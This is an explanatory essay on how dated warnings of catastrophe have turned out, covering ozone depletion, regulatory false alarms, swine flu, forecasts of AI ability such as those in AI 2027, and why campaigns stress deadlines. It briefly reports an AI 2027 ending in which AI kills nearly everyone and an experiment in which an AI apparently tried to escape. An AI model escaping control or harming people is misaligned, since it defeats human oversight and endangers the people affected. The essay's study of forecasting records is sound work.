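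Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years. According to the 2022 international scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to current policies. The size of the hole varies with the weather, so one year's hole is poor evidence for or against recovery. But in 2016 Susan Solomon of MIT and colleagues found that the September hole had shrunk by about 4 million square kilometres since 2000. They attributed at least half of that to falling chlorine and bromine.

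Ozone depletion is therefore one of the clearest averted disasters in the historical record. It is a weaker example of a now-or-never claim, because no particular year was the last in which acting was worthwhile. A treaty signed ten years later would have meant more skin cancer and a later recovery, but it would still have prevented most of the losses in Newman's simulation.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

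Ozone depletion also appears on a list of supposed false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of overreacting to environmental or health risks. They judged only four to be false alarms. The work began with Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007).

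A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. The two researchers used reviews by international bodies where these existed, then national reviews, then journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
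| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false positives were saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of American maize.

Critics' lists of failed scares included at least 28 dangers that the reviewers considered real, which is a useful correction for anyone who copies such a list. But the result doesn't show that only 4 warnings in 88 are false, because the cases came mostly from a few books and articles by people who think governments overreact. They are neither a random sample of warnings nor a complete list of mistakes. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with dangers that regulators missed, but their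 data can't support that comparison because they didn't put a matching list of missed dangers through the same procedure.

The criteria also make false positives hard to find. A case counts as a false positive only if there is strong evidence of safety, but it can count as real if there is a hazard and some exposure to it, however small the harm. Acid rain counted as real because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, although an official assessment had found no known harm to most forests. Cox objected in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that the original study used questionable criteria to call many highly uncertain risks "real". Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

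The number of false alarms depends heavily on the definition, as the MMR case shows. Large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism, so most people would call that a false alarm, but it was not a regulatory false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. If every alarm without regulation and every undecided case were false, the total would rise from 4 to 47, or 53% of the list. That is certainly too high, because the alarms without regulation include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Still, the range from 5% to 53% represents the review's findings better than the 5% alone.

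### Evidence that can separate the two

The swine flu case is the easiest to settle. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and experts thought it might return the next winter. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population before then. About 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme in December because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease.

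Swine flu did not appear anywhere in the world that winter. The vaccine cannot explain this, because four-fifths of Americans and nearly everyone abroad were unvaccinated. Unlike Italy in 1999, they got almost no protection from measures taken by others. Such comparisons are the strongest evidence available, provided that the untreated group faced the same threat and did not benefit from the remedy given to others.

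Testing the mechanism can help before the date arrives. British researchers gave the swine flu virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. Six people are too few to rule out a dangerous epidemic, but the result was a reason to reconsider a cheaper option. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Some officials thought distribution would then take too long. The urgency depended on how much protection a stored vaccine would still give, and the committee's minutes show no real discussion of that question.

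Evidence that a mechanism is real doesn't show how much harm it will do. Two-digit dates did confuse computers, but most of the affected equipment at Cambridge only needed its clock reset. So the number of faults found during repairs is a poor measure of the disaster the repairs prevented. An inspector should also record what each fault would have done if left alone, how soon someone would have noticed it and how long it would have taken to fix. The Cambridge survey came close to doing this, but most organisations kept their findings private.

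If everybody shares the same atmosphere or economy, no group goes without the policies, so a model of what would have happened without them may be the only substitute for such a group. The model should first reproduce what happened under the policies people did adopt. It should also allow for a late response, because people rarely ignore a growing disaster for 50 years. A campaign that compares its results with permanent inaction will overstate its achievement.

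For many expired warnings, nobody has collected any of this evidence. A fair count would list them as unresolved and report the number of false alarms as a range. Better records would narrow the range, but governments have little reason to keep them once a danger has passed. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on the year 2000 problem, and Quiggin found that the official account of the programme was 17 pages long and did not attempt to compare the programme's costs and benefits.

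## How have dated warnings and forecasts about AI turned out?

Warnings about AI usually claim that machines will reach some level of ability by a certain date, and that people will then lose control of them or die. A forecaster can be right about the first claim and wrong about the second, and nobody can fully check the second until the machines exist. Almost every AI forecast that has come due is about ability, so the two claims need separate scores.

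### Early dates for human-level AI

The earliest dated forecasts came from people who wanted AI. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Simon also wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, dates that sentence to 1960, while The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, dates it to 1965. His deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines could not do all such work by either date. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of AI within a generation. Three years later *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he said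 the magazine had misquoted him.

The British mathematician I. J. Good made a more careful forecast in 1965, writing that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. A forecaster who gives something a little over an even chance will often be wrong, so this miss counts less than Simon's. Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not telling people to stop. His only condition was that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

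Some of these forecasts came true decades late. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Anyone who concluded in 1968 that a computer would never beat the world champion made a worse mistake than Simon and Newell did.

The Archive's compilers list 18 predictions from 1958 to 2017 and mark all but one as false. Only one, by the novelist Vernor Vinge, mentions the end of the human era. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the compilers closed the entry in 2023. But in the same essay he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, so it seems fairer to leave the entry open. The compilers also gave the researcher Andrew Ng a deadline of 2021, although he had only said "either now or in the near future". Most of the listed predictions are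 technologists' overoptimistic promises rather than false alarms.

### Ninety-five predictions

The best-known study of dated AI forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when a prediction gave a range. He and Sotala then tested two popular jokes about the field.

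Armstrong and Sotala tested two jokes about AI predictions. The first is that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support it. Of 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 put AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second joke is that AI is always about twenty years away, soon enough to matter but too late to prove anyone wrong during their career. The data fit this one better. About 34% of the predictions they classed as expert, and 39% of the rest, put AI 16 to 25 years away.

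Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts, but that finding rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on another method, such as a model. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

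AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* includes Armstrong's new analysis, which sorts people by occupation. The share of predictions 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for researchers working on general AI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everybody else. The corrected analysis therefore still shows a tendency to predict AI in about twenty years, at least among enthusiasts, but it does not support the claim about experts, which Google DeepMind's 2025 paper repeats.

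All 15 predictions in the database that had expired by 2012 were wrong, because nobody had built human-level AI. The record would look the same whether human-level AI was impossible or a year away. The clustering of the predictions is more informative, because it suggests that people were choosing a comfortable distance into the future instead of working out a date. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that anybody using such a date should be much less certain of it, which allows for AI arriving earlier as well as later.

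Survey forecasts for advanced AI have varied with how the question was asked. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 296 machine-learning researchers, mostly in late 2019. As a group, the researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2060, but those asked for the year matching a given probability gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked for the probability by a given year. In a 2023 survey described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the median forecast was either 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the goal.

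### Yudkowsky's early dates

In 1999, at about the age of 20, Eliezer Yudkowsky set a 2010 deadline for nanotechnology. He warned that somebody was virtually certain to misuse it and that extinction would probably follow. His remedy was to build a superintelligence first, which made this a complete now-or-never claim. In 2001 he guessed that his own team's AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

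Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, collected these and other examples after Yudkowsky announced that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that readers should not give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than those of other informed people. According to Garfinkel, the nanotechnology deadline was a substantial reason for founding what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which at first set out to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work). The false deadline therefore helped lead people to try to speed up the technology that Yudkowsky now considers the greater danger, and on his later view it was lucky that they failed.

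Garfinkel's other examples are harder to judge. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with little computing power writing a program that would improve itself and transform the world within weeks or less. Progress has since depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's position better. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand that now looks like a dead end.

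Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and wrote that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. The AI researcher Richard Ngo still objected strongly. He argued that people who break new ground make big claims and should be expected to get some wrong, while cautious people have cleaner records partly because they have predicted so little. He advised correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still taking his general picture very seriously, because a probability that is twice as high as it should be rarely changes a grant decision.

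Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, answered that some decisions depend heavily on the probability. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a deadly engineered pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it matters in one out of two, which makes the work 5,000 times more valuable. Shah has the stronger argument about urgency. Originality is a good reason to examine a danger someone has noticed, but people who make now-or-never claims are asking others to drop other work, which makes sense only if the probability and the date are roughly right.

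After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly supported his main conclusion about deference and should have explained how he chose the examples. He stood by the charge of a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. When some critics compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay, he replied that few people that age start an organisation to deal with the end of the world they have predicted.

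The two early predictions clearly failed when their dates came, but like the other missed nanotechnology dates, those failures did not show whether the danger is real. He has since declined to give dates, so he cannot miss another one, but his current warning is also open-ended.

### A search for failed predictions of catastrophe

At one conference, Sarah Guo compared fears about AI to fears about trains. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said there that people were starting to discount AI safety advocates because new systems kept coming out and the world hadn't ended. Soon afterwards, a writer who shares the advocates' worries asked Twitter users for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. Nobody sent one that met the writer's admittedly high standard.

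The result is some evidence, because critics had an obvious reason to answer, and the published accusations the writer examined didn't cite such a prediction either. But fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer's followers were mostly on the safety side of the debate. An open call also misses old forum posts and deleted pages. A search limited to AI can easily miss relevant cases such as Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast, which was the right kind of claim from a relevant author but concerned a different technology.

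People did send examples of other things, such as GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI described in February 2019 but did not release in full until that November. Critics remember the company calling it too dangerous to release. OpenAI's stated worry was misuse, such as automated disinformation, and nobody had said that GPT-2 would end the world. In November the company reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so the delay may have been unnecessary.

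Others pointed to three texts from 2023: the open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*. The laboratories did not pause and no catastrophe followed, but none of the texts had given a date for one.

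The writer mainly argued that proposing a rule is different from predicting a disaster, since a city can require sprinklers in every hotel without expecting any particular hotel to burn. This is right, but a proposed rule still implies that the danger justifies the burden of preventing it, and experience can make that judgement look poor. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed strict duties for any model trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to stop work on such a model, or even withdraw it, if they could not prove it "absolutely trustworthy". According to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), training GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10²³ operations, and customers had been using it since 2020. The writer agreed that the threshold was too low and that such proposals contribute to the impression of crying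 wolf.

The closest case to a false alarm involved the protest group StopAI. According to one reply, the group had once warned of extinction from any model above the same threshold, demanded that companies delete all such models, and later removed this from its website. The writer could not verify this. A researcher also complained in the comments that a popular campaign account had implied his team caught an AI trying to escape in real use, when the behaviour came from an experiment. Others thought the account had summarised him fairly.

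The writer ended by accepting that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, or by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the safety community cried wolf. Other prominent forecasts include dates on both sides of that deadline. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate of 5 to 20 years for AGI, "without much confidence", and an early 2024 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it would come in about five. Nobody can say that Altman's forecast has missed before about 2029, or Hinton's before 2043.

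### Forecasters who expected too little

More recent forecasts of AI's abilities have often erred in the other direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, including experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

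| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same general progress in language models drove all four results, so they were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Multiplying the four probabilities, which gives odds of about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, therefore exaggerates their error. General pessimism about technology doesn't fully explain that error, because the forecasters also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did.

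People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people's forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad. If worried people habitually exaggerate, this group should have overestimated AI progress.

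| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

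Respondents' forecasts were too high for software repair and public concern, and too low for cybersecurity, computer use and revenue. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear danger from its models to "high", which it did. Those who expected human-level machines before 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

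A much bolder forecast for FrontierMath failed. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved to "No".

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of experts and superforecasters were for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies predicted in their warnings about imminent superintelligence. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, median forecasts for some harder AI tests stayed low even after the earlier underestimates were known. The panel was divided, though, and the highest quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on one hard programming test by 2030.

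### *AI 2027* as a scored case

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes each stage on the way to superintelligence, with numbers, so people could start grading it within a year. Most forecasters give only a date, and people have to wait until then to check the prediction. In the scenario, AI takes over the work of programmers early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

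When *AI 2027* came out, its authors' median forecasts were already later than the year in its title. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained on a podcast (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026)) that the story followed lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, which had moved later by publication. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* put Kokotajlo's new median at 2028 and the other authors' between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year and because changing it would have been annoying.

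The most likely year and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later decades (the numbers are invented). The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. The authors added a note about this to the scenario's website in November 2025, "to prevent misunderstandings", more than seven months after publishing the scenario with the earlier date in its title.

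In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with what had actually happened. They made the comparison in February 2026 and expressed each result as a pace, so progress that was predicted to take two months but took six would score about a third. Overall, progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
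|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-year | 74.5% |
| $18 billion yearly revenue rate for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation in June | October |

At 65% of the predicted pace, the forecast dates move later. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication, and 21 / 0.65 is about 32 months, which gives December 2027. The end of 2027 was 33 months after publication and becomes mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power to slow, so their adjusted range for the jump from automated programming to superintelligence was mid-2028 to mid-2030. They revised their estimate of the pace to about 75% in July, and to between 70% and 90% in August.

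The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the overall grade depends on which measures they combine and how. In February, averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, but to their credit they preferred the lower figure. For the August grade, they dropped expired items, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions. One of these, the SWE-bench forecast, was a clear miss, so some of the apparent improvement may come from dropping such items.

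The blog Second Thoughts made a more serious objection. By the forecasters' own estimate, the speed-up AI gives programmers was only 17% of what they had predicted, and the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. This matters because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. Part of the shortfall arose because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the starting point, which means they had originally overestimated how useful AI was in early 2025.

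### Revisions in both directions

The forecasters' main milestone is now the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these medians:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
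|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast slipped from 2027 to 2028 and then to 2029, so a sceptic could fairly have suspected the usual habit of postponing a deadline just before it expires. But in 2026 he moved the date about two years earlier, which someone who only wanted to keep the danger at a safe distance would not do. The revisions are still large for such short periods, so none of the dates deserves much confidence. Lifland's August forecast gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

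The April change was based partly on measurements and partly on judgement. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates how long a programming task can be, in human working time, before AI stops completing it reliably. This length had been growing faster than the forecasters assumed. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

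In August they added a simpler method. If AI makes programmers k times as fast today, an Automated Coder would make them K times as fast, and the gain (k − 1) doubles every d months, then the wait is

t = d × log₂[(K − 1) / (k − 1)]

Kokotajlo's estimates were k = 2, K = 20 and d = 5, which give 21 months, or May 2028. But nobody knows k well. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4. With the other numbers unchanged, k = 4 moves the date to September 2027 and k = 1.04 moves it to the spring of 2030. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave him nearly the same date, but he chose the inputs to all three, and the forecasters admitted they might have been subconsciously confirming what they already believed.

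They also clarified in August that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Their earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, although some of the forecasters had left these out. The condition is reasonable, since a forecast of what engineers can do should not depend on guessing what governments will allow. But it creates the same problem as C. P. Snow's condition about restricting nuclear weapons. If the Automated Coder is late and governments or companies have slowed development even a little, people will disagree about whether the forecast failed.

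### Whether catastrophe follows

None of these grades covers the part of *AI 2027* that frightened readers. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and in the other, people slow down and keep control. Nobody can work out which ending is more likely by measuring the growth of revenue or benchmark scores.

The forecasters have been less accurate about how people and governments respond to AI than about the technology. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they said their biggest error was about public concern. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort, which happens by mid-2026 in their scenario, and they doubted that the leading companies had reached the level of security they had described. Kokotajlo made a similar mistake in a 2021 scenario. He foresaw export controls on chips and training runs costing $100 million, but he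 expected AI propaganda to be more effective than it has been. Whether an advanced AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on such responses, so a good record on capabilities does not justify equal confidence in forecasts of catastrophe.

A more general test is whether more accurate forecasters are also more worried. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters at 0.38%. The experts had also been less wrong about AI's progress. But when the Forecasting Research Institute compared individuals, it found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. It measured accuracy across all the scored questions, including those on energy and weapons, so a link specific to AI might still exist.

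The tournament's next forecasts can be checked in 2030. In one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would say by then that AGI exists.

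## Why do campaigns for so many causes say that time is running out?

Kokotajlo and his colleagues kept 2027 in their title after their own median dates had moved later. Campaigners on population, climate and nuclear weapons worked from quite different evidence, but many also announced dates in the near future. One possible reason is that a short deadline makes people more likely to act, an idea economists have tested on charity donors.

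### Deadlines and donations

Damgaard and Gravert (2014), in *Now or never! The effect of deadlines on charitable giving*, ran two field experiments with a large Danish charity. In May and June 2013, the charity emailed or texted about 62,000 past donors to ask for gifts. An anonymous donor would add 10 kroner (about $2) to each gift by email, or 5 kroner to each gift by text, if it arrived by a deadline that Damgaard and Gravert varied at random.

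| Appeal | Deadline | People contacted | Share who gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 3 days | 8,732 | 0.36% |
| Email | 10 days | 8,704 | 0.34% |
| Email | 10 days, with a reminder | 8,721 | 0.53% |
| Email | 34 days | 2,900 | 0.31% |
| Text | Midnight the next day | 14,871 | 3.92% |
| Text | 3 days | 14,882 | 3.92% |
| Text | 34 days | 3,302 | 3.48% |

The length of the deadline had no detectable effect on how many people gave. Whatever the deadline, most gifts came in the first two or three days, which Damgaard and Gravert called a "now-or-never" effect. The reminder raised the number of gifts by about half. The journal version (Damgaard and Gravert, 2017) covers about 53,000 people and also reports no detectable effect of deadline length.

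The null result does not rule out a useful increase in giving. Short deadlines drew slightly more gifts by text, and the sampling error allows for anything from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 30%. The effect on the mailing list was clearer. About 3% of people given short text deadlines asked the charity to stop contacting them, compared with 1.5% of those given 34 days. For every thousand texts, a short deadline brought in perhaps four extra gifts of 25 kroner and lost the charity about 16 extra contacts.

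The researchers' university, Aarhus, announced a more striking finding under the headline *Longer deadlines make people donate more money*. Text donors could give only a fixed 25 kroner, so any difference in the size of gifts had to come from the email groups. The email group with a 34-day deadline had only nine donors. The working paper reports their average gift as 417 kroner but their total as 1,650, which would be 183 kroner each, about the same as in the groups with shorter deadlines. The reported average and total can't both be right, so the headline deserves much less confidence than the null result.

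Everyone in the Danish study had a deadline, but Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021), in *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, included people who had none. They wrote to 3,276 New Zealanders and promised $10 to charity for each person who completed a five-minute survey. The response rate was 8.3% with no deadline, 6.6% with one week and 5.5% with one month. If a one-week deadline made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the first two groups would still arise by chance about one time in eight, but the results show no sign that the deadline helped. Knowles and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which adding phrases such as "now is the time to give" to a charity's letters did not raise donations.

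Deadlines seem to help when people act for their own benefit. When the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir offered students $5 to return a long questionnaire, 60% did so with a five-day deadline, 42% with three weeks and 25% with none. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a survey of about 11,000 shopping websites, records countdown timers or limited-time messages on 437 of them. Campaigners who copy this tactic may find that it works better for coupons than for causes. In a street test described in McGill Delve's *Limited-time offers are limits on free will*, a researcher offered passers-by chocolate in return for a donation. When he cut the time limit to 30 minutes, interest dropped because people suspected "some kind of rip-off".

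### Choosing the urgent task

A deadline might still affect which cause people choose, even if it does little to make them give. In *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) studied choices between an urgent task and a more valuable one. In one experiment, summarised by the marketing newsletter Why We Buy, people could earn either three or five chocolates for the same work. When the offer of three expired in 10 minutes and the offer of five in 24 hours, 31.3% took the smaller reward, compared with 13.3% without the short deadline.

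*People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines* (Ercolano, 2018) reports that the effect appears even when participants have no good reason to hurry because the task takes less time than the deadline allows. The effect was stronger in people who felt generally busy, and weaker when the experimenters reminded participants of the payoffs at the moment of choice.

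More than two-thirds of the participants still took the better reward, and choosing between chocolates is very different from choosing between careers. But somebody comparing causes could easily make the same mistake. The loss from waiting is the value of acting now multiplied by U, the share of that value that waiting destroys. People who choose the expiring offer are paying attention to U and neglecting the value of acting now. The reminder suggests a simple remedy, which is to ask what each cause would achieve before asking how soon its window closes.

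### Habit

Fundraisers have kept using deadlines despite this thin evidence. In *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, Mathur, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organisations in the 2020 American elections and measured six tactics for getting people to open a message. Three deceive the recipient directly, for example by making an email look like part of an ongoing conversation, and the median active sender used them 5% of the time. The other three rely on sensational wording, curiosity and pressure, and the median active sender used them 37% of the time.

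That 37% combines pressure with ordinary clickbait, so it doesn't measure how common false deadlines are. It also describes election campaigns, so it isn't evidence about climate scientists or AI researchers. It does show how routine the style has become in fundraising emails. *Strategies for Writing Compelling Email Subject Lines*, an article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, teaches the style and suggests "Two Hours Until Our Fundraising Deadline" as a subject line. The emails were "out in full force" again in the summer of 2026, according to MPR News' *‘Action required,’ ‘Leadership chose, YOU’*.

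Campaigns may keep saying that time is running out because of what fundraisers measure. Mathur and colleagues found that senders test versions of an email against each other and refine their tactics based on the results. Senders can easily count the people who open a message or give that evening, but such a test will miss those who leave the list next month or stop believing deadlines from anybody. The sender gets the extra opens, while the loss of trust hurts every other campaign too.

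Some fundraising deadlines are real. Philanthropy Daily contrasts an "arbitrary deadline" with a shelter that needs 500 warm coats before winter. A coat that arrives in April is of little use that year, but a campaign can spend a gift in much the same way if it arrives the morning after an arbitrary deadline.

### How the most alarming estimate gets heard

Urgent claims would dominate public debate even if every advocate were honest and careful. Suppose ten groups work on ten different problems, and each problem really leaves 20 years in which to act. Each group estimates its own window with a random error, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 years. The chance that all ten errors fall below some value x is the tenth power of the chance that one does. If Φ(x) is the chance for one error, measured in standard deviations, the average size of the largest is

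E = ∫ x d[Φ(x)¹⁰] ≈ 1.54

The same holds for errors towards alarm, so the shortest of the ten estimates will be about 7.7 years too short on average. A newspaper that reports only that estimate will tell its readers they have about 12 years, even though nobody exaggerated. A donor who compares all ten groups and funds the one with the shortest estimate makes the same error. With 100 groups, the shortest estimate would be off by 2.5 standard deviations on average.

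This calculation assumes that the groups make independent mistakes. If they rely on the same data or models, they share some of their errors, and the gap between the most alarming estimate and the rest shrinks. The calculation also assumes that all the causes are equally urgent. If their true urgency varies as much as the errors do, about half of the gap between the most alarming estimate and the average reflects a real difference in urgency. The cause with that estimate is then probably more urgent than most, but less urgent than the estimate implies.

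Rode and Fischbeck found that climate forecasts without stated uncertainty were more visible online, which is consistent with this kind of selection. In AI, for example, the figure that spread in September 2026 was Hubinger's 10%, not the 3% that AI experts had given in the 2022 forecasting tournament. But Hubinger's figure was newer and he works at a leading company, so journalists had reasons to report it other than its size. Jones (2026) complains in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence", but he gives no count of the coverage. At least one outlet, Zeteo, published opposing essays on whether the threat was real.

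### When attention is the thing that runs out

Some advocates hurry because they correctly judge that their opportunity will be short. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three things that usually develop separately: the problems officials worry about, the proposals specialists have prepared, and the political mood. Occasionally an election or a crisis brings them together, and a proposal that had no chance before can pass. Kingdon called this a policy window. It closes when sympathetic officials leave, when people feel they have dealt with the problem, or when another crisis draws attention away.

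A warning that time is running out is sometimes correct, as it would have been for American health insurance in early 1965. Supporters of national health insurance had been trying since the 1940s, and in the 1950s many of them turned to a smaller scheme for older people. Lyndon Johnson's landslide in November 1964 gave them the votes, and Congress created Medicare the following July. In the 1966 elections, the Democrats lost 47 seats in the House of Representatives.

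The economist Anthony Downs explained in a 1972 essay why public interest fades even if the problem remains. In what he called the issue-attention cycle, specialists know about a problem before most people do. Some event then alarms the public, which at first expects a quick solution. People gradually learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, and many become discouraged or bored. Then another issue draws their attention. But the agencies and programmes that governments set up when concern was highest often survive, so advocates have a strong reason to get a law passed while people are still alarmed.

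Fortune gives a similar explanation for why warnings about AI have been received differently over time. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, ChatGPT was only five months old and data centres were not yet a political issue. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, much of the public treated the turmoil as an internal company story. By September 2026, a warning could add to an existing public backlash against the industry. The larger audience is therefore little evidence that the danger had grown.

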